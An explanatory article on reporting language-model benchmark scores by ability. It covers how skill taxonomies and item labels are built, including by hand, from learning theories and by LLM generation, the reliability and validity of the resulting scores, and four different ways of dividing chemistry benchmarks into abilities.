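# Reporting language model benchmark results by ability: how skill labels are made and whether the scores are valid

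## What does it mean to report a benchmark score by ability?

A language model benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers give the whole collection to a model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives), mark each answer, and usually publish the share that the model got right. Reporting by ability means naming the abilities that, say, a chemistry benchmark calls on, labelling each question with the ones it needs, and publishing a separate score for each ability. The practice comes from educational testing, where the aim was to find out what a student had failed to learn. It assumes that the labels correctly identify the abilities each question needs, and that scores with different names measure different things.

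### One figure, and what it leaves out

Each question or task in a benchmark is an *item*. Sᵢⱼ is the mark of model i on item j, 1 for right and 0 for wrong (some benchmarks allow fractions). The usual score over n items is the average, θᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes two criticisms of this score. First, it combines the separate skills that the items require, so two models with 0.63 and 0.65 on a mathematics benchmark may differ considerably in algebra or geometry. Second, it depends on how many hard items the benchmark contains, so adding fifty easy items would raise every model's score even though the models hadn't changed.

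An average score can hide large differences between subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test now usually called MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, averaged 43.9%, where guessing gives 25%. Its accuracy ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, and the average alone would not have shown that it was close to guessing in college chemistry.

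An average can also hide differences between models. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) pooled twelve benchmarks and found that three then-leading models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored within 0.4% of one another overall. Yet Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two on items that involve computing molar mass (the mass of a standard quantity of a substance) and 19% less accurate on items that involve applying constitutional law. These gaps are among the widest found in a search over hundreds of abilities, so luck will account for part of their size, but the legal weakness appeared under several related labels.

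A developer whose model does badly at chemistry would like to know whether to add training material on molecular structures or on arithmetic. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives such targeted training as one motive for reporting scores by ability, along with choosing a model to suit a task and planning what new benchmarks should cover. Software can also choose a model for each question, which is called routing. Moayeri and colleagues sent each question to whichever of their three models had the best record on the abilities involved, and gained about 3% in accuracy over using any single model. Arda and colleagues built a router that matched their strongest model at a quarter of the cost.

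Routing and training depend on different properties of a score. Routing works if a model's accuracy on past items with a given label predicts its accuracy on new items with that label. The router would do just as well if all the labels were consistently renamed. But a developer who buys arithmetic exercises because of a low "calculation" score assumes that the name correctly identifies the cause. Good routing results are therefore evidence that the groupings predict accuracy, but only weak evidence that the names are correct.

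### Two models and eight items

An invented chemistry benchmark might have eight items and a list of three abilities: recognising structure (seeing what a drawn molecule contains), calculation, and predicting properties. The list is an *ability taxonomy*. Real taxonomies are often trees, and they vary in *granularity*, meaning how finely they divide the subject. The chemistry taxonomy of Zhang and colleagues has 58 entries. An *ability label* is a name from the taxonomy attached to an item. Papers also call it a "skill", "tag" or "attribute".

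| Item | Structure | Calculation | Property | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the reactive group in a drawn molecule | 1 | 0 | 0 | right | right |
| 2. Decide whether two drawings show the same molecule | 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 3. Find the number of moles in 10 g of table salt | 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 4. Find the concentration of a diluted acid | 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
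| 5. Say which of two named liquids boils at a higher temperature | 0 | 0 | 1 | right | right |
| 6. Say which of two named acids is stronger | 0 | 0 | 1 | right | right |
| 7. Find the molar mass of a drawn molecule | 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | wrong |
| 8. Say which of two drawn molecules dissolves better in water | 1 | 0 | 1 | right | wrong |

The three columns of ones and zeros are the *Q-matrix*, a table of items against abilities with a 1 wherever an item needs an ability. The items with a 1 in a given column make up a *slice*. The simplest *ability score* is accuracy on the slice. If qⱼₖ is the entry for item j and ability k, model i's score for ability k is Σⱼ qⱼₖSᵢⱼ / Σⱼ qⱼₖ. Statistical models offer other ability estimates. A model's full set of ability scores is its *ability profile*.

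| | All items | Structure | Calculation | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 5 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Model Y | 5 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Both models score 62.5%, but the choice between them still matters for laboratory arithmetic. Their profiles need careful reading because some items count toward more than one ability. The eight items fill ten places in the slices, since items 7 and 8 each appear in two. Item 7 requires a model to work out which atoms a drawing contains and then add up their masses, and both models fail it. Judging by the other rows, X probably read the drawing correctly but added the masses incorrectly, while Y may have misidentified the atoms. Either way the item is marked 0, which lowers both models' structure and calculation scores. Y loses one point under calculation and another under property, even though it correctly answered all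 four items that need only those abilities.

Averaging the ability scores does not recover the total either. The two models tied overall, but X averages 58% and Y averages 53% because item 8, which only X got right, counts under two abilities.

This overlap is common in real benchmarks. When Arda and colleagues had a language model list the skills behind each of 9,523 items, it named 2.9 per item on average. Moayeri and colleagues warn that low accuracy on one of their slices could come from a weakness in another skill that its items also tend to need. One solution is to add items that each need a single ability. The chemistry benchmark *ChemInsight* (2026) supplements 203 questions, many of which need several skills, with 50 single-step questions, of which 30 test recognising structure and 20 test reasoning from structure to properties.

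The property items may be easier than the structure items, so X's scores of 3 of 3 on property and 3 of 4 on structure don't show that it is better at properties than at structures. In *GLUE*, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks with a separate diagnostic set, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) told users to compare models on the diagnostic set, not categories. They had picked the diagnostic examples by hand, so the difficulty of each category depended on which examples they chose.

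### Topic, process and trait

The word "ability" has three meanings in this literature. It can mean a *topic*, which is what an item is about, such as acids or geometry. It can mean a *process* needed to solve the item, such as reading a drawing or adding up masses. Or it can mean a *trait*, a lasting property of the model that shows up over many items, such as weakness at calculation.

Some researchers separate topic from process. Moayeri and colleagues reserve "skill" for how a model must operate and use "attribute" for what the item deals with. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, gives every question exactly one domain label and one skill label. The study examines the error that remains however far the models are scaled up, and the separate labels make it possible to test whether that error is associated with the domain, the skill,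 or particular pairings of the two. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish domain knowledge from cognitive processes, but they call both abilities and score each model on both, so a single profile includes "algebra" and "multi-step problem solving".

An old result from GPT-3 shows why the difference matters. When Hendrycks and colleagues prompted the model to spell out the order of operations in arithmetic, it did so correctly, but when given (1 + 1) × 2 to complete, it answered 3. Reciting the rule and applying it are different processes within the same topic, so a score by topic cannot separate them. MMLU has 203 high-school and 100 college chemistry questions, which range from recalling facts to solving problems, according to *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025). GPT-3's 26% on the college set could reflect missing facts or failed calculations. Hendrycks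 and colleagues speculated that calculation was the more likely problem because nine of the model's ten worst subjects were mathematical or calculation-heavy, but professional law and moral scenarios were also among its weak subjects.

Getting from process to trait takes another step. An item can be labeled by reading it and its solution, without considering any particular model. The label then describes one way to reach the answer, but a model may use another. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* points out that multiple-choice chemistry questions can often be answered by eliminating implausible options, without any chemical reasoning. An ability score is a claim about a model, so it can mislead even when the labels, which describe only the items, are reasonable.

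### Reliability, validity and the general factor

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a score across models that would recur if someone repeated the measurement, for instance with new items of the same kind. If the variance is the sum of a stable part T and an accidental part E, reliability is T/(T + E), which ranges from 0 (all accidental) to 1 (all stable). In the invented benchmark, a single answer changes the calculation score by 33 percentage points, so that score's reliability is unlikely to be high.

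*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is named after. A score can be reliable without it. For example, if every calculation item presented its molecule as a drawing, the calculation score might be consistent across repeated tests but mostly measure the ability to read drawings. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) makes the practical point that users have little interest in how a system does on a particular mathematics benchmark and mainly want to know whether it can do mathematics.

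Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 61.2% had a target defined as a composite of several parts. They advise designers to measure the parts separately. This supports reporting scores by ability, but it also adds work because each part needs its own evidence of validity. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers in the review gave any such evidence even for the benchmark as a whole.

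A *general factor* is a single dimension of overall strength that accounts for much of the variation among models on all items. If it accounted for nearly all of the variation, a model that was better at calculation would be better at everything else too, and a profile would mostly repeat the total score, with some noise. X and Y don't fit this pattern because their ranking changes from one ability to another, but with only eight items this could be chance. Profiles of real models may still be redundant in this way. Kearns observes that statistical methods from the study of human abilities tend to extract one dominant factor from benchmark results, and that this factor seems to be a proxy for model size.

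### From subject headings to labels on single items

Labels on individual test items predate the big benchmarks. In the 1990s, the FraCaS suite sorted small inference problems by linguistic phenomenon. Sugawara, Kido and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation Metrics for Machine Reading Comprehension*, had four annotators mark questions from six reading tests with the skills each required. The list of 13 skills included coreference resolution (working out whom "she" refers to) and understanding causes. In *Prerequisite Skills for Reading Comprehension*, Sugawara (2017) used similar labels on one of those tests, a set of children's stories, to compare four systems skill by skill, and found that questions needed skills in combination. GLUE ranked systems by their average score over nine tasks and also included 1,100 diagnostic examples, each tagged with the phenomena it displayed. The categories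 have never been standard. According to the *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025), for example, FraCaS makes adjectives a main category, while GLUE files them under the structure of predicates and their arguments.

Tagging by hand takes more work with every item, and the large general benchmarks that followed labeled whole groups of items instead. MMLU used school and professional subjects, some of them split by level, such as high-school and college chemistry. BIG-bench, a collaborative collection of more than 160 tasks, attached keywords to each task. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced DeepMind's model Gopher, reports results on 62 of these tasks grouped by keyword. The keywords mix different kinds of category. "Chemistry" is a topic, "causal reasoning" is a process, "truthfulness" is closer to a trait, and "multiple choice" is an answer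 format. The groups hold from 1 to 49 tasks, and a task can belong to many groups. "Chemistry" and "physical reasoning" each contain only one task, and it is the same task, so their scores are identical. The later *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) names eleven broad reasoning skills behind an earlier set of 23 BIG-bench tasks, but it also derives them from whole tasks rather than individual items.

Researchers went back to labelling single items once language models were good enough to do it. Moayeri and colleagues had GPT-4o write out a solution to each of 46,000 items and name the skill used at every step. This produced about 690,000 labels, of which people checked 640.

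## How are the ability lists and labels made?

Some benchmark designers write their own short list of abilities for labelling items. Others borrow a list from a theory of human learning or cognition, or let a language model name abilities as it works through the items. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, kept a fixed list but replaced the yes-or-no label with a rating of how much of each ability an item demands. The choice affects every later score because a list can omit an ability, which then gets no score, or split one ability into two that are scored separately.

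In item 3 of the invented chemistry benchmark, a solver has to find the number of moles in 10 g of table salt. This requires knowing that table salt is sodium chloride, recalling the masses of the two elements, adding them to get about 58.4 g per mole, and dividing 10 by that to get about 0.17. The Q-matrix listed the item only under calculation and had no column for knowing the formula, so the labels could not show that the item required this knowledge.

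### A list written by researchers

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *FLASK*, wrote a list of twelve skills for judging how well a chatbot follows instructions. They adapted it from an earlier classification of question-answering skills, and also drew on the reading skills of Sugawara and colleagues. The twelve fall into four groups:

- Logical thinking: correctness, robustness (no contradictions or overlooked cases) and efficiency (no wasted steps).
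- Background knowledge: factuality and commonsense understanding.
- Problem handling: comprehension of the instruction, insightfulness, completeness and metacognition, which here means awareness of what one cannot answer.
- User alignment: readability, conciseness and harmlessness.

Each skill is defined by a question about the response, such as whether it explains enough or whether its final answer is right. Labeling an item with a skill means that graders should judge answers to that item by that quality. The graders, either people or GPT-4, follow a written rubric to score each answer from 1 to 5 on each of the item's skills. They can give the same answer 5 for readability and 1 for logical correctness, a distinction that slice accuracy cannot show.

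Ye and colleagues collected 1,740 instructions from 122 datasets. For each one, they gave GPT-4 the instruction, a reference answer and the twelve skill definitions, and had it pick the three most relevant skills. At first they set no limit, and GPT-4 assigned skills such as readability and comprehension to most of the instructions. They wanted to score each skill only on instructions that call for it, and a logic problem doesn't need readability in the way that a request for a LinkedIn profile summary does. They found that a limit of three gave the best balance between assigning such skills too widely and leaving them out where they mattered. GPT-4's choices also depended on the order of the list, so they shuffled the definitions for every instruction.

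Because of the cap, the question about table salt and a request for a long business plan would each get exactly three labels, so the number of labels doesn't show how complex an item is. Adding a thirteenth skill to the list could also displace one of an item's three labels, even if the item hadn't changed.

Metacognition posed a different difficulty, because whether a question is beyond a model's abilities depends on the model. Ye and colleagues used GPT-4 as their reference and applied the label only to questions that need a sense the model lacks, such as whether it likes the taste of pizza, and to questions about the future. The label is therefore relative to a text-only model of 2023, and they expected that new abilities might require them to revise the list.

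Scoring the listed skills separately revealed differences that an overall score would have hidden. When Ye and colleagues compared four sizes of one model, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, the logical skills improved quickly with size, while metacognition hardly improved beyond the smallest model. But some scores are related because of how the skills are defined, such as completeness, which rewards detail, and conciseness, which penalises excess. Across twelve models, average response length correlated at 0.74 with completeness and at −0.73 with conciseness. Writing longer responses could therefore raise a model's completeness score and lower its conciseness score without any change in its knowledge or reasoning ability.

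### Lists from theories of learning and cognition

Bloom's taxonomy is a classification of teaching goals that Benjamin Bloom and other American educators published in 1956. It has six levels: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. A later revision turned the nouns into verbs and moved the making of new things to the top. In chemistry the revised levels might look like this:

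| Level | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Remembering | Give the formula of table salt |
| Understanding | Explain what a mole is in your own words |
| Applying | Find the number of moles in 10 g of table salt |
| Analysing | Work out from several measurements which impurity a sample contains |
| Evaluating | Judge whether the measurements justify that conclusion |
| Creating | Design an experiment to measure the purity of the salt |

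The levels classify what a teacher wants a student to do, but an item can fail to test its level if the student has seen it before. Someone who has memorised the answer to the third task is only remembering. This is a serious problem with language models, because their training text may contain the item and its solution.

Researchers have used Bloom's levels both to sort existing tests and to write new ones. According to Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Zhang and others reported in 2025 that existing datasets concentrate on remembering and understanding and contain little creative reasoning. In the 2026 journal version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues describe how Cao and others extracted the single objective behind a question and wrote new questions to test it at each of the six levels. Zhou and colleagues object that this method works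 only for questions with a single objective and tests only one level at a time.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme, the dominant framework for describing human intelligence, came instead from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden dimensions that could explain the correlations among many people's scores on many tests. The scheme is a tree with general ability at the top, broad abilities (such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge and processing speed) below it, and narrow abilities at the bottom. The ADeLe Team, which created Zhou and colleagues' scales, notes that *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and others, 2025) calculates a percentage from the scheme's categories.

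It is an open question whether a list that describes people also suits language models. The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis detects only abilities on which the members of a population differ, so an ability that every model of one generation has, or that every model lacks, never appears as a factor. Human populations are stable enough for the method to work, but the population of models changes within months, so the team prefers to fix a list in advance. The same reasoning is also a reason not to copy the human list unchanged, because its divisions reflect how people differ from one another. Zhou and colleagues started partly from this scheme but left out working memory and processing speed, which they consider uninformative about AI systems.

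Fang and colleagues built the most elaborate recent list from human cognitive science, with 91 subskills in 14 domains. They took candidates from psychology textbooks, and ten research assistants then searched fifty years of literature for definitions and tests. The team merged, kept or dropped candidates according to how distinct they were and how much they mattered for language models. Finally they arranged the domains in three layers:

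- Primitive: perception, attention and memory.
- Constructed: two kinds of language competence, reasoning, emotion, and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want.
- Integrative: metacognition, social reasoning, planning, creativity, cultural competence and moral reasoning.

A domain's layer depended on how early the domain develops in children and which other abilities it builds on. When these criteria conflicted, the abilities it builds on counted for more.

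Although the list is based on a theory, many of the decisions behind it don't follow from that theory. Fang and colleagues dropped fine motor control, split language into literal meaning and use in context, and kept cultural competence and moral reasoning as separate domains because people now use models in socially sensitive settings. The order of the layers is also uncertain. They note that models have done well on difficult reasoning tests while failing at basic operations such as counting. If a model can do well on higher-layer abilities while lacking lower-layer ones, the upper layers may not depend on the lower ones as they do in people. Fang and colleagues treat such dependencies as hypotheses, and the way they made the list doesn't confirm them.

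They have so far used the list to label research papers, not test items. Using several models as annotators, they mapped 15,934 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 onto it. Language meaning came up in 22.3% of the papers and reasoning in 21.3%, while six domains each appeared in fewer than 2%. In 10 of the 14 domains, a single subskill appeared in at least 90% of that domain's papers, so labeling by the 91 subskills separated the papers hardly more finely than labeling by the 14 domains would have. Labels on single test items might be spread more evenly, because a paper covers more than an item does.

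### Names that a model makes up

A list of abilities written in advance can leave out skills that the test items require. In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, Didolkar and colleagues (2024) derived their list from the items instead. They had GPT-4 name the skill needed for each problem in a large mathematics set, group those skills into broader ones, and relabel the problems with the broader skills. They used the labels to improve prompting, by showing a model worked examples that required the same skill as the problem it had to solve.

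Moayeri and colleagues extended this approach. Most of their benchmarks combine images and text. They told GPT-4o to list only one skill per solution step and to give it at least three names, from general to specific. In their example, a step that identifies a symbol on a sheet of music gets the names "visual recognition", "symbol identification" and "treble clef recognition", under the heading "perception". For the table salt question, one step might yield "chemistry", "molar mass" and "molar mass of sodium chloride". Each name counts as a separate label, so a single step puts the item into several slices of different sizes.

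The 46,000 items produced 202,000 steps and about 128,000 different names. Only 278 of the names applied to at least 100 items, the minimum that Moayeri and colleagues set for a slice. To merge near-duplicates, they converted each name into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped names whose embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. "Trigonometry" and "trigonometric calculation" just reach that threshold. They labelled each group with the name closest to its centre. Merging raised the number of slices to 332, because some names that had too few items on their own had enough together. Pooling the benchmarks gave 51% more slices than working within one benchmark at a time.

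Moayeri and colleagues have the model write a solution first because, they argue, the wording of a question often doesn't reveal the skills it needs. To test this, they took 20 skills from one benchmark and searched a second benchmark for items that needed them. Searching by skill label found relevant items far more often than searching by the text, the image or a description of the content. However, GPT-4o both wrote the labels and judged which items were relevant, so the test may favour its way of naming skills.

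They also compared the method with simply asking GPT-4o to list the relevant skills, using 1,195 items. Writing a solution gave 9.98 skills per item on average, against 6.32 for the direct request. To measure how specific each name was, they counted the items in the full collection that carried a very similar one:

| Items with a very similar skill | Names from a direct request | Names from written solutions |
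|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 2,494 | 2,399 |
| 10 to 99 | 1,184 | 1,420 |
| 100 or more | 596 | 945 |

When asked directly for skills, the model produced 596 skill names broad enough for a slice. When asked to write out solutions to the same items, it produced 945. The increase may come more from the instruction to give several names per skill, which the direct prompt lacked, than from the solutions. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may partly explain why the names also vary more in how broad or specific they are.

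The result is a flat collection of overlapping groups of items. *EvalTree* (Zeng et al., 2025) organises ability names into a tree instead. A model describes the ability that each item tests, and a program repeatedly divides the items into smaller groups with similar descriptions. A model then writes a description for each group from the descriptions below it. Each branch has its own accuracy score, and a search through the tree finds branches where the evaluated model does badly. Nobody has to choose one level of detail beforehand, since an item counts toward every branch above it. But the shape of the tree depends on which descriptions the program treats as similar.

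### Ratings of how much an item demands

Each of these labels is either present or absent, so adding 2 and 3 and solving a hard equation can both be labeled "calculation". Accuracy on the items with that label then depends on how many are easy and how many are hard. Zhou and colleagues addressed this by rating every item on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or above. Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities and five cover knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make an item harder but aren't abilities. A nineteenth measure, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess would fail.

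They adapted the cognitive scales from an earlier list based on human psychology, animal cognition and AI research, dropping abilities such as hearing that do not apply to text. Each scale has a rubric with a general description, a description of every level, and three example items per level. Two of their illustrations show that the same item can have different levels on different scales. The Sally-Anne task, which asks where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away, may be level 4 for modelling other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which As are Bs and which Bs are Cs may be level 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for modelling other minds.

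A full rating of an item is a row of 19 numbers. This table uses the scales of Zhou and colleagues, but the levels for the table salt question are invented for illustration.

| Scale | What it covers | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | Locating particular details in a body of information | 1 |
| Verbal comprehension | Understanding text | 1 |
| Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words | 0 |
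| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming new concepts and drawing analogies | 1 |
| Identifying relevant information | Recognising what helps to solve the task | 1 |
| Critical thinking processes | Monitoring several lines of thought | 1 |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Recognising the limits of one's knowledge | 1 |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | Reasoning about others' beliefs and intentions | 0 |
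| Logical reasoning | Applying rules to premises | 1 |
| Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers and quantities | 2 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | Understanding how objects relate in space | 0 |
| Applied sciences | Knowledge of medicine, law, engineering and similar fields | 0 |
| Customary knowledge | What most people learn from daily life | 1 |
| Formal sciences | Knowledge of mathematics, logic and computing | 1 |
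| Natural sciences | Knowledge of physics, chemistry, biology and similar fields | 3 |
| Social sciences | Knowledge of history, psychology, the arts and similar fields | 0 |
| Atypicality | How unlikely the item is to have appeared elsewhere | 1 |
| Volume | How long a competent person needs, on a logarithmic scale | 1 |
| Unguessability | Chance that a guess fails | 100% |

GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks in this way. The ratings show demands that a benchmark's description leaves out. For example, Zhou and colleagues found that a set of civil service exam questions, which its makers present as a test of logical reasoning, also required considerable ability on most of the other scales.

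To turn ratings into ability scores, Zhou and colleagues take one scale at a time and plot a model's success rate against the level of demand. They leave out any item that has a higher level on another scale, so that the demand in question is the highest or tied for the highest. Then they fit a falling S-shaped curve, which in its usual form is

P(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(a(d − θ))),

where P(d) is the chance of success at demand level d, a is the steepness of the curve, and θ is the ability. At d = θ the chance is exactly one half. An ability of 4.3 therefore means that the model would solve about half of the items at level 4.3, more of the easier ones and fewer of the harder ones.

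An ability score of this kind does not depend on how many hard items the benchmark contains. For example, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability score of 4.3 in natural science knowledge and an average accuracy of 62%, both based on about 3,800 items. If the test repeated its 699 level-5 items 500 times, average accuracy would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each level, and therefore the ability score, would stay the same. The score also does not depend on which other models took the test.

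But these scores are sensitive to small changes in the ratings. With the invented levels, the table salt question counts toward natural science, where its level is highest, and not toward quantitative reasoning, even though the Q-matrix listed it only under calculation. If the rater had given quantitative reasoning a 3 instead of a 2, the question would have counted toward both. Such ties mean that the abilities still overlap, and Zhou and colleagues found very few items that make only one demand.

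The top of the scale is another weak point. Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point of zero success at level 20 to every curve and give it half of the total weight. If a model still solves most level-5 items, its ability score lies above 5, where there are no real items, so the score depends heavily on the artificial point. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a later application of the scales, reports almost entirely linear progress over time but warns that the lack of items above level 5 weakens the estimates for the most capable models.

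Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings predict which items a model will get right. For each of 15 models, they trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, on the 19 numbers. They compared it with a random forest that used embeddings of the question's words and with a small language model trained on the full text of the questions. They scored each predictor by the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

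| Items to predict | Ratings | Word embeddings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did as well as the trained language model with a tiny fraction of the computation. On new tasks they did slightly better, and their probabilities were much closer to actual success rates, with an average error of 0.022 against 0.075. When the researchers held out entire benchmarks, the ratings' score fell to 0.75, and the scores of the two alternatives fell much further. The loss was largest for models trained to reason at length. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of items hard enough for those models.

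These results are good evidence that the ratings describe something real about the items, but weaker evidence for this particular division into abilities. Three of the 19 numbers (atypicality, volume and unguessability) are not abilities, and Zhou and colleagues expected them to account for an important part of the predictability. The predictor also uses the item ratings rather than the ability scores. A set of ratings could predict well because together they measure how hard an item is.

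### How prompts, thresholds and granularity decide the list

A blank in the Q-matrix means something different under each method. In FLASK, it means three other skills seemed more relevant. When a model generates the skill names, a blank may mean only that the model used a different name or left the skill out. Moayeri and colleagues accept that their lists may be incomplete, and doubt that a complete list is possible, since most skills can be broken down into smaller ones. With the graded scales, a rater has to give a level for everything on the list, so a 0 is a judgement that the item makes no such demand. Slices from the three methods will therefore differ even where the abilities have the same name.

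The wording of the prompt can determine which skill names appear. Moayeri and colleagues asked for both broad and narrow names, while Arda and colleagues prohibited "logical reasoning", "problem solving" and any other label that would fit more than 15% of the items. They required phrases of five to ten words that combine a process with a topic, and told the model to keep breaking a skill down until fewer than 100 items in a test of 10,000 would share it. In a collection of 46,000 items, that would rule out any skill with more than about 460. Many of the largest slices in Moayeri and colleagues' results could not have entered this list, although Arda and colleagues later grouped similar names, which made their categories broader again.

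Labels also depend on what the labeller sees. Arda and colleagues labelled 2,470 mathematics and science items twice with the same model and prompt, once from the question alone and once with a reference solution added. The overlap between the two sets of labels, measured as the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.37, compared with 0.73 for two runs on the question alone. Adding the solution therefore changed the labels much more than chance variation did. Both sets may be right, since a question may suggest several approaches and a solution shows only one.

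Merging requires deciding when two names refer to the same ability. Moayeri and colleagues required a similarity of 0.95 to merge names into a slice, but only 0.85 to count two models' labels for an item as a match. They used the stricter threshold for slices because the looser one would have produced fewer, larger groups whose names had less in common, making the groups harder to name. With a strict threshold, however, two slices can contain the same ability under names that fall just short of it, and a profile will then list that ability twice.

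Choosing how narrow to make the abilities involves a similar compromise. Narrow abilities are more informative, but fewer items test each one, so their scores are less certain. Moayeri and colleagues call their minimum of 100 items per slice arbitrary and note that a lower one would produce more slices with less reliable accuracy. A list can also be more detailed in areas of practical importance. Ye and colleagues, who labelled topics as well as skills, made coding its own domain because it matters so much for language models, but grouped philosophy, religion and psychology into one.

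Predictive accuracy does not determine how many abilities a list should have. Zhou and colleagues predicted about as well with 11 broader dimensions as with the full set, and even with just the six most useful ones. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the ratings to choose smaller subsets of benchmarks, has 16 dimensions. The ADeLe Team reports that the initial choice of taxonomy is not very important, provided that researchers test its predictions and select the dimensions that matter for a given model and set of tasks. As with routing, though, a list can predict well even if its abilities are misnamed, and several equally predictive lists may give different names to the same failure.

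## How has chemistry been divided into abilities, and what do the divisions show?

Between 2023 and 2026, four research groups divided chemistry into 3, 12, 6 and 58 abilities to test language models. Their lists overlap only in part, and the groups often assign the same task to different abilities. Models also tend to score low on tasks that require writing out a molecule, whichever ability the task is assigned to, so the ability names may not describe what the scores measure.

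A text model cannot take a drawing of a molecule as input, so most chemistry benchmarks use SMILES, a notation from 1988 that represents a molecule as a line of characters. Ethanol is CCO, two carbon atoms followed by an oxygen atom. Acetic acid is CC(=O)O, where the parentheses mark a branch and the equals sign a double bond. Matching digits mark the two atoms that join to close a ring. The notation leaves out most hydrogen atoms because the usual bonding rules imply them. One molecule can have several valid strings, so OCC is also ethanol. The main alternative is the systematic name defined by the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which for acetic acid is "ethanoic acid".

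### Four lists and how far they match

In *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2023) chose eight practical tasks in discussion with chemists and sorted them under three capabilities. "Understanding" covers converting between molecular names and predicting properties. "Reasoning" covers predicting a reaction's product, predicting its yield, selecting reagents, and retrosynthesis (working backwards from a product to its starting materials). "Explaining" covers describing a molecule in words and designing one that fits a description. They tested five models on random samples of 100 items.

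*ChemEval* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) groups 42 tasks into twelve dimensions, and the dimensions into four levels: advanced knowledge, literature understanding, molecular understanding and scientific deduction. It describes the levels as progressive, but its results don't fit a simple progression. ChemSpark, a chemistry model from iFLYTEK, where several of the team work, had an accuracy of 41% on the first level, against 56% for the general model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a third-level task, translating molecules from one notation to another, ChemSpark got 71% exactly right and Claude got 10%. The first level is in Chinese and the other three are in English, so a gap between the first level and the rest could come from the language.

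Two of the twelve dimensions are question formats: "objective questions" (multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and true/false) and "subjective questions" (short answers and calculations). Calculation therefore has no dimension score of its own. Most tasks have only 20 items, and the dimension for reaction mechanisms contains a single task. In *ChemEval*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later expanded the benchmark to 62 tasks, some with images. According to *A Hierarchical Benchmark for Chemistry LLMs*, a summary of the newer version, the benchmark now has 13 dimensions and 3,160 questions, but some tasks still have about 20 questions.

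*ChemInsight*, from November 2026, concentrates on organic chemistry and has six dimensions, which its designers letter A to F:

- A: recognising reaction types
- B: generating structures in context
- C: calculation and counting
- D: reasoning from structure to properties
- E: predicting selectivity (which of several possible products a reaction favours)
- F: spatial imagination

Zhang and colleagues list 58 abilities, which cover the topics of a general chemistry course, from gas laws to radioactive decay, as well as thinking skills such as multi-step planning.

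The table lines up the four lists by what a model has to do. The matches are approximate because they are based on names and definitions.

| Task | Guo and colleagues | Huang and colleagues (2024) | *ChemInsight* | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert a molecule from one notation to another | Understanding | Molecular understanding | Only in a separate diagnosis set | Functional groups and nomenclature; representation translation |
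| Predict a property from a structure | Understanding | Molecular understanding | D | No direct match |
| Predict the product of a reaction | Reasoning | Scientific deduction | A and B | Representative reactions |
| Choose reagents or conditions | Reasoning | Scientific deduction | No direct match | No direct match |
| Design a molecule from a description | Explaining | Molecular understanding | No direct match | Representation translation |
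| Calculate an amount | None | Advanced knowledge | C | About a dozen entries |
| Extract facts from a paper | None | Literature understanding | None | Data handling and extraction |

The tasks are easy to match between the two papers, but their ability names differ. Guo and colleagues would call a model weak at explaining if it cannot design a molecule from a description, while Huang and colleagues would call it weak at molecular understanding. In both cases the answer is a SMILES string, which is not an explanation in the ordinary sense.

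The lists also divide some areas much more finely than others. Zhang and colleagues give three entries each to crystals and electrochemistry, but only one to all the characteristic reactions of organic chemistry. Most of what ChemInsight tests would fall into two or three of the 58 abilities, and most of the 58 have no counterpart in ChemInsight. Converting scores from one list to another would require labelling the same items with both.

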